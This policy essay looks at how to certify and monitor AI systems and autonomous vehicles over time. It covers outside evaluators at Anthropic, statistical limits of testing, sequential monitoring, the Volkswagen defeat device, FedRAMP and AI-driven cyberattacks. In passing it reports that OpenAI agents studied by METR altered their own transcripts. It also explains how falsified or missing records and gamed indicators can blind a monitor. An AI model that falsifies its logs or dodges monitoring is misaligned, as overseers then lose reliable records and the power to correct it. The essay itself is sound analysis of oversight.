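In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun receiving nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬,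 2026) reports these details.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't take back, and is too close to the company. METR discloses that the research centre it works from also hosts some employees of AI companies and that some of its staff have strong social ties to such employees, which would probably require an accountant to give up an audit.

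Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A supervisor works for a regulator that can give the bank orders, while METR can only publish. But METR's access was still useful because it made Anthropic examine its own files more closely. Anthropic found its fourth incident because staff were putting together transcripts for METR.

The first results of the closer access appeared on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

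METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers. This may well be true, and METR was free to give its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But the public still gets the verdict without most of the evidence, as with the classified tests of airport screening, and so can't check most of the reasoning.

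In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation that would make risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories compulsory, and let the government block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic could certainly afford compliance more easily than a new competitor. That is a good reason for somebody other than the companies to write the rules and choose the evaluators, but it doesn't show whether the checks would work.

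A law could give the evaluators the authority that Gyges finds they lack, but it would do less to speed up detection. Anthropic took 81 days to tell the police about the false tip and about seven months to find the January incident. At that pace, a 90-day wait could end before anyone knew what the new model had done.

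## How much can testing and monitoring prove?

A 90-day wait is useful only if somebody can learn enough in that time, which depends mostly on how often the feared event happens. The maker of the supermarket's forty delivery robots could measure within a week how often they get stuck at a kerb, but it might need centuries to measure how often they kill somebody.

### Three divided by n

If trips are independent and each has the same unknown chance p of failure, the probability that a vehicle completes n trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A record of 3,000 trips without a failure therefore supports a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 trips. To support a claim of fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a fleet has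 to drive about 300 million miles without a death.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, brought the argument into the debate on self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than the American rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same reasoning, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

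Estimating the death rate takes even longer. To estimate it to within 20%, Kalra and Paddock would need to observe 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough for a similar claim about injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving before release could not establish safety where deaths are concerned, and they recommended regulations designed to change as the evidence comes in. Schneier was still quoting their argument in December 2025, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*.

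### 271 million driverless miles

Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The second figure is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. There could easily have been eight by chance, but that would still be an 86% reduction.

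Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference in fatal crashes, and it doesn't publish a separate count of them. Even if nobody had died, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock required. The comparison would also be rough, because the death rate they used covers all American roads, while Waymo's published results cover mainly city streets.

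The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 68% fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. It also reports 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though on a small sample. In the study itself, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) warn that differences in crash reporting make such comparisons difficult.

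This is strong evidence that Waymo's service causes fewer injuries than the driving it replaces. Nobody can say the same of a company that doesn't publish its mileage, and TechSpot notes that American companies must report crashes but not miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types. This method covers every company that reports crashes, but it doesn't measure how often any of them crashes.

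### What an update does to the evidence

The rule of three assumes that every trip has the same chance of failure, but Waymo's miles come from many versions of its software, and that chance may differ between versions. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so a version that stayed in use for a month would cover about 17 million. If nobody died in that month, Waymo could claim that the version causes fewer than 18 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit more than sixteen times the human rate.

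Waymo pools crash data from all its software versions and defends this as common practice. Researchers who studied automatic emergency braking, for example, pooled systems from several manufacturers. Pooling is a reasonable way to find out whether the service as a whole has reduced injuries, but it can hide a problem with one version. If the latest update had doubled the rate of injury crashes and been in use for a month, the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles, a change too small to notice. Waymo relies on its own evaluation before release to judge whether each new version is safe.

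Insurers can't ignore the problem because they have to price the next version. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, writes that "each software release is a discontinuous change in the insured risk". Jang's model estimates a crash rate by starting from an overall average and adjusting for the city, the software version and the combination of the two. The more local data there is, the more weight the model gives it relative to that average.

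Jang tried the model on 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas. Each city's own records got a weight of between 12% and 46%, so even the best-documented city's estimate depended more on data from the other cities than on its own. The model also needs an assumption about how much cities and versions tend to differ. With a common default, its predictions for new cities ranged over several orders of magnitude. Jang chose a narrower assumption that made the predictions usable, but based it on judgement rather than the crash data.

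### How much may carry over?

The 95% bound in the rule of three doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the car is safe. To get a probability, an assessor can use Bayesian inference, which means saying beforehand how likely each possible failure rate seems and then revising those beliefs as the miles accumulate. Few assessors could justify a complete set of starting beliefs, so a more cautious school uses only the ones they can justify.

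*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that needs only a partial belief from an assessor, such as 90% confidence, based on engineering evidence, that a car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. Many complete sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. In that worst case, a car that misses the target is only slightly more dangerous than a human driver, because such a car is the hardest to tell from a good one.

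The odds in favour of the good car then start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each mile without a death makes the dangerous car slightly less plausible, and 69 million such miles raise the odds to the required level. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million, far more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The first assessor needs fewer miles because they were already 90% sure that the car was extremely safe, so the miles only had to add five percentage points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this initial confidence could come from simple safety backups, which engineers can verify thoroughly, and from the record of similar systems.

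The same method can deal with an update. Suppose that the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor has some confidence that the new version is no worse. To reach the same conclusion about the new version, it must drive this much further without a death:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
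| 80% | About 170 million |

The last row requires more miles than the 69 million the old version needed from scratch because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version's design and has only a weaker, second-hand belief about the new one. A very long clean record for the old version can even count against the update. Such a record fits best with the old version being nearly perfect, and in the worst case, that is also when the new version is dangerous.

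At Waymo's pace, even the 99% row requires more than a month of driving by the entire fleet for each update. No amount of driving by the old version can justify the 99%, because the figure is about the change. Support for it could come from comparing the old and new programs and repeating the tests that the differences affect. It could also come from experience with earlier updates, but the rule of three applies there too. To support the figure from experience alone, a company would need about 300 past updates, none of them harmful, which would take 25 years at one update a month.

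The calculations assume that miles are independent and equally risky, which Zhao and colleagues describe as an approximation. Failures can cluster, for example when a car that misjudges one flooded street soon meets another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the independence assumption and treats the chance of one failure immediately following another as a separate unknown.

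These methods are much more practical for modest claims. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a vehicle in a restricted industrial or agricultural setting that must fail less than once in 1,000 miles. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the vehicle is ten times more reliable than that needs fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure, instead of about 3,000 under the simple rule. A maker could repeat that test after every update.

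### Adding up evidence after each trip

An ordinary statistical test is run once on a fixed amount of data, but in-service monitoring never stops. If a maker runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every morning, it will eventually get a false alarm even if nothing has changed. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a solution during the Second World War for inspecting military supplies. The inspector adds up the evidence item by item and stops as soon as the total is strong enough.

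Let p₀ be the normal rate of some event and p₁ the higher rate that the monitor should detect. After n trips with k events, the score is

score = k · ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − k) · ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the record's probability at the higher rate to its probability at the normal rate. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches ln(1/α). If the rate stays normal, the chance of any false alarm is at most α, however long the monitoring continues.

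Suppose that a robot normally has one event, such as a collision with a pedestrian's leg, in 10,000 trips, and the maker wants to detect a doubling. Each event adds 0.693 to the score, and each trip without one subtracts about 0.0001. For a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the threshold is ln(1,000), or 6.908. If the rate really has doubled from the start, the average number of trips before the alarm is roughly

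ln(1/α) ÷ [p₁ · ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) · ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))] = 6.908 ÷ 0.0000386 ≈ 179,000.

The alarm comes after about 180,000 trips, during which the robots hit 36 people. At the normal rate they would have hit 18, so 18 extra people are hit before the alarm. If each of the supermarket's forty robots makes 20 trips a day, this takes about seven and a half months.

The delay depends on the size of the change and on how many false alarms the maker will tolerate:

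| Change to detect | Chance of ever alarming falsely | Average delay | Events by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 event in 10,000 trips doubles | 0.1% | 180,000 trips | 36 |
| 1 event in 10,000 trips doubles | 5% | 78,000 trips | 16 |
| 1 event in 10,000 trips rises tenfold | 0.1% | 5,000 trips | 5 |
| 1 death per 100 million miles doubles | 0.1% | 1.8 billion miles | 36 |

The true delays are slightly longer, because the last event usually pushes the score above the threshold rather than exactly to it. Monitoring quickly detects a large deterioration, and a tenfold rise among the robots would show up in about a week. Detecting a doubling of the death rate is practically infeasible, because it would take about nine years at Waymo's pace in early 2026. By then, 36 people would have died instead of 18.

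Wald's score is slow to detect a change that comes late. After a million normal trips with 100 events, the score has fallen to about −31. If the rate then doubles, the score takes about 970,000 trips to reach the threshold, instead of the 180,000 it would take from zero. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a remedy that factories still use, which is to reset the score to zero whenever it would fall below zero. A long good record then no longer delays the detection of a recent deterioration. But with these resets, the maker can no longer guarantee a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. A false alarm will come eventually, and the maker can only choose how long that takes on average.

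Page's version is better for a fleet that gets regular updates. A maker can also start a new score with each release.

### Warning events

Because serious harm is rare, makers watch for more common events, such as hard braking, near misses or a safety driver taking the wheel. If a robot normally brakes hard on one trip in 100, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 1,800 trips by the same formula. The supermarket's robots would complete those in just over two days.

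Warning signs such as hard braking are useful for tracking harm only while the two rise and fall together, and an update can change that relationship. Suppose a car's old software often braked hard for shadows. The new version ignores shadows, so hard braking falls by half, but it also ignores some people in dark clothes. The monitor would show an improvement while collisions increased.

Even if injury crashes do predict serious ones, the ratio between them may be different for a new kind of driver. About one in 18 injury crashes in Waymo's human benchmark caused a serious injury or death. Applying that ratio to Waymo's own roughly 183 injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones, but there were about three. The prediction was too high in this case, but the same method could underestimate serious crashes for another company or Waymo's next version.

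The number of takeovers by safety drivers is a particularly doubtful indicator of safety. Zhao and colleagues argue that a falling trend in takeovers can help a company plan its testing but should not support a safety claim. The number also depends on how cautious the drivers are and which streets the company picks, so it can fall without any change in the software.

Watching many indicators at once makes it more likely that one of them will catch a problem, but *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) points out that it also brings more false alarms and more misses. If each of 50 indicators has a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 5%. To bring the total back to 0.1%, the maker has to raise each threshold from 6.9 to 10.8, and every alarm then takes more than 50% longer. The paper also notes that an adversary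 may be able to game a known set of indicators, and that monitoring can miss harms nobody thought to define.

### Attackers don't follow a rate

The calculations so far treat failures as chance events with a steady probability. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a possible new cause of crashes, but their formulas can't account for them. If nobody attacked Waymo's cars in 271.3 million miles, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about one attack per 90 million miles, but that figure would be worthless as a forecast. The recalled Jeeps also had a clean record until two researchers found a way to hack into them.

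The rule works slightly better for deliberate attacks. If fifty security testers independently spend a week each attacking a robot and all fail, the success rate for testers like these is probably below 6%. But if the true rate is only 1% and a hundred similar attackers try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, and a successful attacker can repeat the attack on the other thirty-nine robots or sell it. The result is also weak evidence about attackers who have more time or help from someone at the modem's supplier.

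In security, evidence about what attackers could do is generally better than evidence about what they have done so far. Singapore's buses, for example, can't receive updates over the air, so no attacker, however motivated, can compromise them that way. An engineer may also be able to prove, without millions of miles of driving, that no message from the mobile network can reach a vehicle's brakes, provided that the description of the vehicle is accurate.

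A maker can also count failed logins or rejected commands and apply Wald's or Page's score to the counts. This will expose a clumsy intruder, but not a skilled one who already has a valid password and so causes no failures.

### The diesel scandal

A product can also pass an accurate test and behave differently everywhere else. For decades, authorities in Europe and America measured car exhaust in a laboratory by running the car on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised the test, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully ran the emission controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

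The cars would have passed a repeat of the laboratory test. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by putting portable measuring equipment into three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled its American cars for a software change, but when California's regulator tested the change, emissions were still too high. The company admitted what it had done only when regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

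Europe had already been preparing road tests, and the scandal gave it a strong reason to finish. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass an emissions test on public roads as well as in the laboratory. At first, a diesel car on the road could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, but the EU later tightened this allowance. Further rules extended road testing to cars in service, up to five years old or 100,000 kilometres, and let independent laboratories test them as well as manufacturers and authorities. The wider reform of vehicle approval in 2018, which included spot checks on approved vehicles, was also largely a response to the scandal.

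Many of the early diesels that met the EU's Euro 6 limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory emitted several times that limit on the road. Independent testers have generally found much lower emissions from diesels approved under the road test, often near or below the laboratory limit. But the official test covers only a limited range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, and some cars still emit much more outside that range, where manufacturers have less reason to keep emissions low.

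The Volkswagen case is encouraging for in-service testing, but it was easier than most security problems because the cars polluted on every ordinary trip, so testers needed only a few cars and a few days. A compromised robot may behave perfectly for a year and then open one door. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that a finite test cannot constrain what a compromised system does afterwards, whereas monitoring with the power to stop the system can limit the harm.

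Being able to stop a system matters as much as monitoring it. If an alarm takes the supermarket's robots off the street within ten minutes, an intruder has about ten minutes to act after the alarm, but may have a week if the alarm only goes into a weekly report. A runtime monitor can stop a single machine even faster if the monitor's rules cover the danger.

### Late alarms, missing events and false records

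Monitoring can't undo harm that happens before the alarm. In the robot example, an average of 18 extra collisions happen before the alarm. A lower threshold would reduce that to about eight but cause more false alarms. An attacker could also do the harm quickly instead of spreading it over months. One malicious command to a fleet of driverless taxis could cause a hundred crashes in a minute, and even a perfect count of them would only confirm harm that was already obvious.

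Unrecorded events are a more subtle problem, because a surprisingly small gap in the records can keep the monitor from detecting a change. Suppose the rate of collisions has doubled, but the robots' new software fails to register light contact, so 30% of collisions go unrecorded. The recorded rate is then only 1.4 times the normal one. Collisions now add less to the score than uneventful trips subtract, so the score falls on average and the alarm will probably never sound. The two balance when about 28% of collisions go unrecorded. A gap that existed all along does less damage, because the normal rate would already reflect it.

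Gaps of this size are common in road data. According to Waymo, American regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that only damage property are not reported to police. Driverless cars with good sensors should leave far fewer crashes unrecorded than human drivers do. But crash sensors can't detect data theft or the quiet testing of a stolen password, because neither involves a physical impact.

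Falsified records are worse, since an intruder who controls the log can choose exactly what is missing. The OpenAI agents that METR investigated had altered parts of some of their own transcripts, and Cruise left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its crash reports. More data from the same source won't help, because the formulas only work if every record is true. The supermarket would need a second record that the robots can't change, such as the log kept by the apartment doors. If that log listed 212 openings in a month and the robots reported 209, the supermarket would know that three were missing, but only after whoever came through the doors had left.

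## What limits continuous certification in practice?

The supermarket would have to pay someone to compare the robots' log with the doors' log, and give that person the authority to stop the robots when the logs didn't match. The US government has faced the same practical problems since 2011 in approving cloud services for its agencies. Its programme, FedRAMP, is the fullest working example of continuous security certification, and it has struggled with cost, delay and neglected monitoring.

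### What FedRAMP scans, and how often

FedRAMP certifies a cloud service after an outside assessor examines it, and every federal agency can then reuse the assessment. Each agency decides whether to use the service, and is supposed to keep reviewing the provider's security reports for as long as it uses the service.

Until this year, most providers scanned their systems for known flaws once a month. In June the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets security rules for federal civilian agencies, issued a directive that cuts the deadline for the most urgent repairs to three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*. CISA gave AI as one reason, because it leads people to find more flaws and leaves less time to repair them (Inside Privacy, *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*). FedRAMP (2026) then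 called monthly scanning "insufficient" and brought its new rules forward by six months, to 7 December 2026. Providers that aren't ready can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP says it will revoke the certification.

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets different intervals for services of low, moderate and high sensitivity:

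| | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan a sample of similar machines | Every 7 days | Every 3 days | Daily |
| Scan everything likely to drift from its approved settings | Monthly | Every 14 days | Every 7 days |
| Scan everything else | Every 6 months | Monthly | Monthly |
| Reduce the danger from the worst flaws that attackers can reach online | Within 4 days | Within 2 days | Within 12 hours |
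| Reduce the danger from the least urgent flaws | Within 192 days | Within 192 days | Within 192 days |

A provider "should" do these things, but the list of what it "must" do is shorter and vaguer, and includes finding and managing flaws "promptly". The repair deadlines also run from the provider's evaluation of the flaw, so much depends on its judgement, as it does when a carmaker classifies an update. Still, one very sensible binding rule requires the provider to treat a breakdown in the scanning itself as a vulnerability.

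Incident reports have tighter deadlines. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a provider has 15 minutes to report a serious incident in a highly sensitive service, and one business day to report a minor incident in a less sensitive one. UN Regulation No. 155 does not require carmakers to report attacks nearly that quickly.

### Ten unanswered emails

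In late 2025, FedRAMP tried to warn providers about an emergency and found that many of its messages didn't reach them because they had neglected their inboxes. It now tests the contact addresses every quarter. In July 2026, 652 services answered and ten did not, even after FedRAMP emailed them repeatedly and asked their government customers for help. FedRAMP (2026) named the ten and said they would lose their certification on 5 August unless they produced a corrective plan by 4 August.

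One of the ten was the Knightscope Autonomous Security Robot, a patrol robot certified at the moderate level in January 2025, according to FedRAMP's *Knightscope Autonomous Security Robot (Knightscope ASR)*. Missing an email means that an urgent warning about the robot might have gone unread for weeks, whatever the scanning had found, but it doesn't show that the robot is insecure.

Agencies have neglected their side of the work too. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) found that four agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three of the eight cloud systems it examined. The Department of Veterans Affairs couldn't show that it collected or reviewed audit logs for either of its systems. The State Department couldn't show that it had reviewed one provider's reports, and said a reorganisation had moved the responsible teams. Eight systems are too few to represent the whole government,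 and missing records don't prove that the work wasn't done. But most of these agencies believed they were monitoring continuously, so they were unlikely to fix the problem without an outside audit.

### The Pentagon's permission without an expiry date

The US Defense Department normally authorises a computer system for a limited period. In 2022 it created a continuous authorisation, which has no expiry date according to the department's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022). For a system to qualify, its managers must monitor its security controls in near real time, respond to attacks as they happen, and build the software through an approved, secured process. The official responsible for the system makes the case, and the department's chief information security officer decides.

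The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* also requires a penetration test by a qualified outside party within 90 days and every year thereafter. The managers agree on alert thresholds in advance. If a problem exceeds these thresholds, the security provider or the assessor can start a review, and the chief information security officer may revoke the continuous status. The system can then keep running under its ordinary authorisation.

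That fallback would be useful for vehicles. A maker that monitored its fleet badly could lose the right to release updates without prior approval, but its vehicles could stay on the road. Authorities would probably be more willing to impose that penalty than to ban sales.

### Costs and delays

Eight cloud providers told GAO they had spent $12.4 million in total on FedRAMP authorisations between 2020 and 2022, with individual estimates from $300,000 to $3.7 million. Agencies estimated their own costs at $12,000 to $706,000 per service. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) warns that these estimates aren't comparable. One provider's figure of $367,000 covered only the assessor's fee, while others included staff and new equipment. Only one agency counted the yearly reassessments, so the figures are of very little use for estimating the cost of continued checking. FedRAMP proposed making providers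 report their assessment costs but dropped the idea in February 2026, according to its list of notices.

In late 2024, final FedRAMP authorisation took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Almost 90 services were waiting, and FedRAMP planned to finish 50 in the year. By September 2025, it had cleared the queue and cut its final review to under 30 days (FedRAMP, 2025). It did this partly by moving nearly all its staff onto the backlog and partly by checking less in the final review, where it no longer tried to eliminate every risk.

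FedRAMP's 20x reform replaces long written reports with automated, machine-readable evidence. Providers can also now notify customers of a significant change instead of waiting for approval, which had taken 4 to 12 months according to the Business Software Alliance, a trade group. This is clearly better for urgent repairs, but a bad change can reach agencies before anyone outside the provider has looked at it.

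A first authorisation at the Pentagon can take six months to three years, and the delay sometimes adds more than $1.5 million per system, according to a working-group report quoted by FedTech (2025). *Outpaced*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that more than a decade of reforms hasn't solved the problem, and attributes this to the underlying legal authorities and conflicting incentives as well as the process itself.

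### What changes when the machine moves?

A bus carrying passengers at 60 km/h cannot be taken out of use like a faulty cloud server, because it has no spare to take over. Vehicles are also harder to reach than servers, which a cloud provider can access at any hour. At any given time, some vehicles are in garages, tunnels or storerooms with flat batteries. FedRAMP lets cloud providers scan a sample of identical machines, which works for servers that run the same software but would miss the one robot with a bent camera mount.

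A faulty repair is more dangerous in a vehicle than in office software. A security update that adds a 20-millisecond delay would go unnoticed in a payroll program, but in a brake controller it would require new stopping tests. FedRAMP's twelve-hour deadline could still work for a vehicle if the maker met it by blocking a network connection or lowering the top speed, then took longer over the permanent repair.

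The Pentagon has had to deal with part of this problem because its continuous authorisation can cover software built on shore and installed on Navy ships. The ship keeps its own authorisation, and the ship and shore teams need agreements for sending software to the ship and test results back. Similarly, a carmaker could get continuous approval for the way it builds updates, but the vehicle would still need its own approval.

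### An attack for $168

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. AISI had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in, and both models did original security research to get through. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

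The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. AISI has said that its test networks generally also lack penalties for setting off alarms. The target was a company network, so the results may not carry over to cars. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the older of the two models succeeded on 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on none in the most difficult category.

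Even so, $168 is very little compared with the cost of a skilled human team, and the reviews are slow. Owners of the older Jeeps waited eighteen months for a repair. UN rules require a carmaker to report on security once a year and allow its company certificate to last up to three years. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security task that AI can complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* adds that newer models have since beaten that trend. If the 4.7-month doubling continued, the tasks AI can complete would become about six times as long between yearly reports and about 200 times as long between three-yearly audits. The trend is recent and may not last, but even at a much slower pace, a penetration test from the start of a three-year certificate would be nearly worthless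 by the end.

Authorities also cannot count on a few American companies to keep such models away from attackers. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, and that people can easily bypass their safeguards. AISI cautions that this lag may not hold for the most recent jumps in ability.

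Defenders can buy the same AI models as attackers. A robot maker that once paid for a yearly penetration test could run an automated attack on every release for a few hundred dollars, and an authority could do the same without asking the maker. This would probably help most with finding flaws, but the steps after a flaw is found often take longer.

 Somebody still has to repair the flaw, test the repair and get it into every vehicle.

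### When the update causes the failure

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to software that monitors Windows computers for intruders. The file made the software try to read a 21st piece of data where only 20 existed, which crashed 8.5 million computers by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing often couldn't receive the correction, so technicians had to repair many by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

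A bug in CrowdStrike's automatic check let the file through. The company also sent such files to all its customers at once, because the files were meant for responding quickly to new attacks. Afterwards it began releasing them in stages, which slows the response somewhat.

Vehicles have had similar trouble. In October 2025, an over-the-air update caused some Jeep hybrids to lose power, sometimes while people were driving them.

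AI is adding to the pressure to patch. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. The director of national intelligence, however, attributed the NSA's outage to patching flaws that AI had found. Because only that outage has a known connection to patching, the episode is weak evidence that faster patching causes more failures overall.

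### Repair it tonight or test it first?

Baldini's 2020 study for the European Commission, *Testing and certification of automated vehicles (AV)*, describes the need for a "fine balance" between sending updates in time and testing them properly.

Suppose 5% of new updates have a fault that would stop the fleet and cost €400,000, and each day of testing finds half of the remaining faults. The first day of testing then saves €10,000 on average, the second €5,000, the third €2,500 and so on. Until the update is sent, attackers could use the security flaw it repairs to do €1 million of damage. If they can reach the flaw over the internet and have a 2% chance of exploiting it each day, every day of waiting costs €20,000 on average, and the maker should send the update at once. If the attack needs physical access and the daily chance is 0.1%, waiting costs only €1,000 a day, and four days of testing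 are worthwhile.

No maker knows these numbers well, and a faulty brake update could kill people, not just stop a fleet. But a maker can often avoid the choice by reducing the danger first and testing the repair afterwards, as in the minibus example.

Makers can also reduce the risk of an accident like CrowdStrike's by leaving minor flaws for later, so that they rush fewer updates. CISA's June directive (2026) speeds up repairs of high-risk flaws and defers action on the rest. But a maker has to reassess the deferred flaws whenever a vehicle's connections change.

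### Too few assessors

FedRAMP called hiring and keeping qualified staff its "single biggest risk" in September 2025, when it had nearly ten vacancies that a federal hiring freeze prevented it from filling. The Pentagon's weapons testing office has a similar problem. Its remaining officers told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee after staff cuts, often outside their own fields, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some of the programmes no longer overseen had finished testing or been cancelled.

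Transport authorities have to compete for people with the relevant skills. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) notes that these skills are concentrated in private companies. Baldini recommended checking whether Europe's accreditation schemes were adequate for auditing carmakers' security.

Tiered checks are the most practical answer. Suppose an authority receives 1,000 updates a year and a full examination takes one person 40 working days. Fully examining every update would require about 180 people. If software screens the evidence so that only 50 updates need a full examination and the rest take half a day each, about 11 people are enough. The authority would then depend heavily on the screening, so it should also fully examine a random sample of the updates that the software passed. A sample of 20 would require about four more people.

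Automation can't replace all the specialists, because somebody has to notice when the screening software checks for the wrong things. Public funding for training and salaries would help supply these specialists, but only after several years.

### Who pays the assessor?

Cloud providers choose and pay the firms that assess them, and carmakers often pay the technical services that test their vehicles. An assessor that is too strict may lose the next contract. Aviation's delegated certification has a similar conflict, because the manufacturer employs the people who check the design. Cloud providers also complained to GAO that FedRAMP's assessors were inconsistent, though the inconsistency may simply reflect differences in skill.

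Good evidence on how to reduce the conflict of interest comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India, where factories used to hire their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories instead. A common fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories cut their pollution.

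An authority could copy the Gujarat approach by charging makers a levy and assigning the assessors itself. Rechecking the assessors' work would be harder than in Gujarat, because two competent testers may find different flaws in the same vehicle. Instead, the authority could occasionally give assessors a vehicle with known hidden flaws and count how many they report. Airports do something similar when they insert false threats into X-ray images.

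### A car that outlives its support

Many cars stay on the road for 10 to 15 years, which is longer than most suppliers want to keep repairing old software. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on products with digital parts, requires makers of many other goods to fix vulnerabilities for as long as people can reasonably expect to use the product. This requirement applies from 11 December 2027, and the minimum is five years unless the product's expected life is shorter.

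The Act excludes vehicles covered by EU type approval because they have their own security rules. It should cover the supermarket's delivery robots if they go on sale after that date. A robot built to last ten years would then need ten years of fixes. For cars, UN Regulation No. 155 formally keeps the manufacturer responsible until no vehicle of the type is in use, but it sets no minimum number of years for providing updates.

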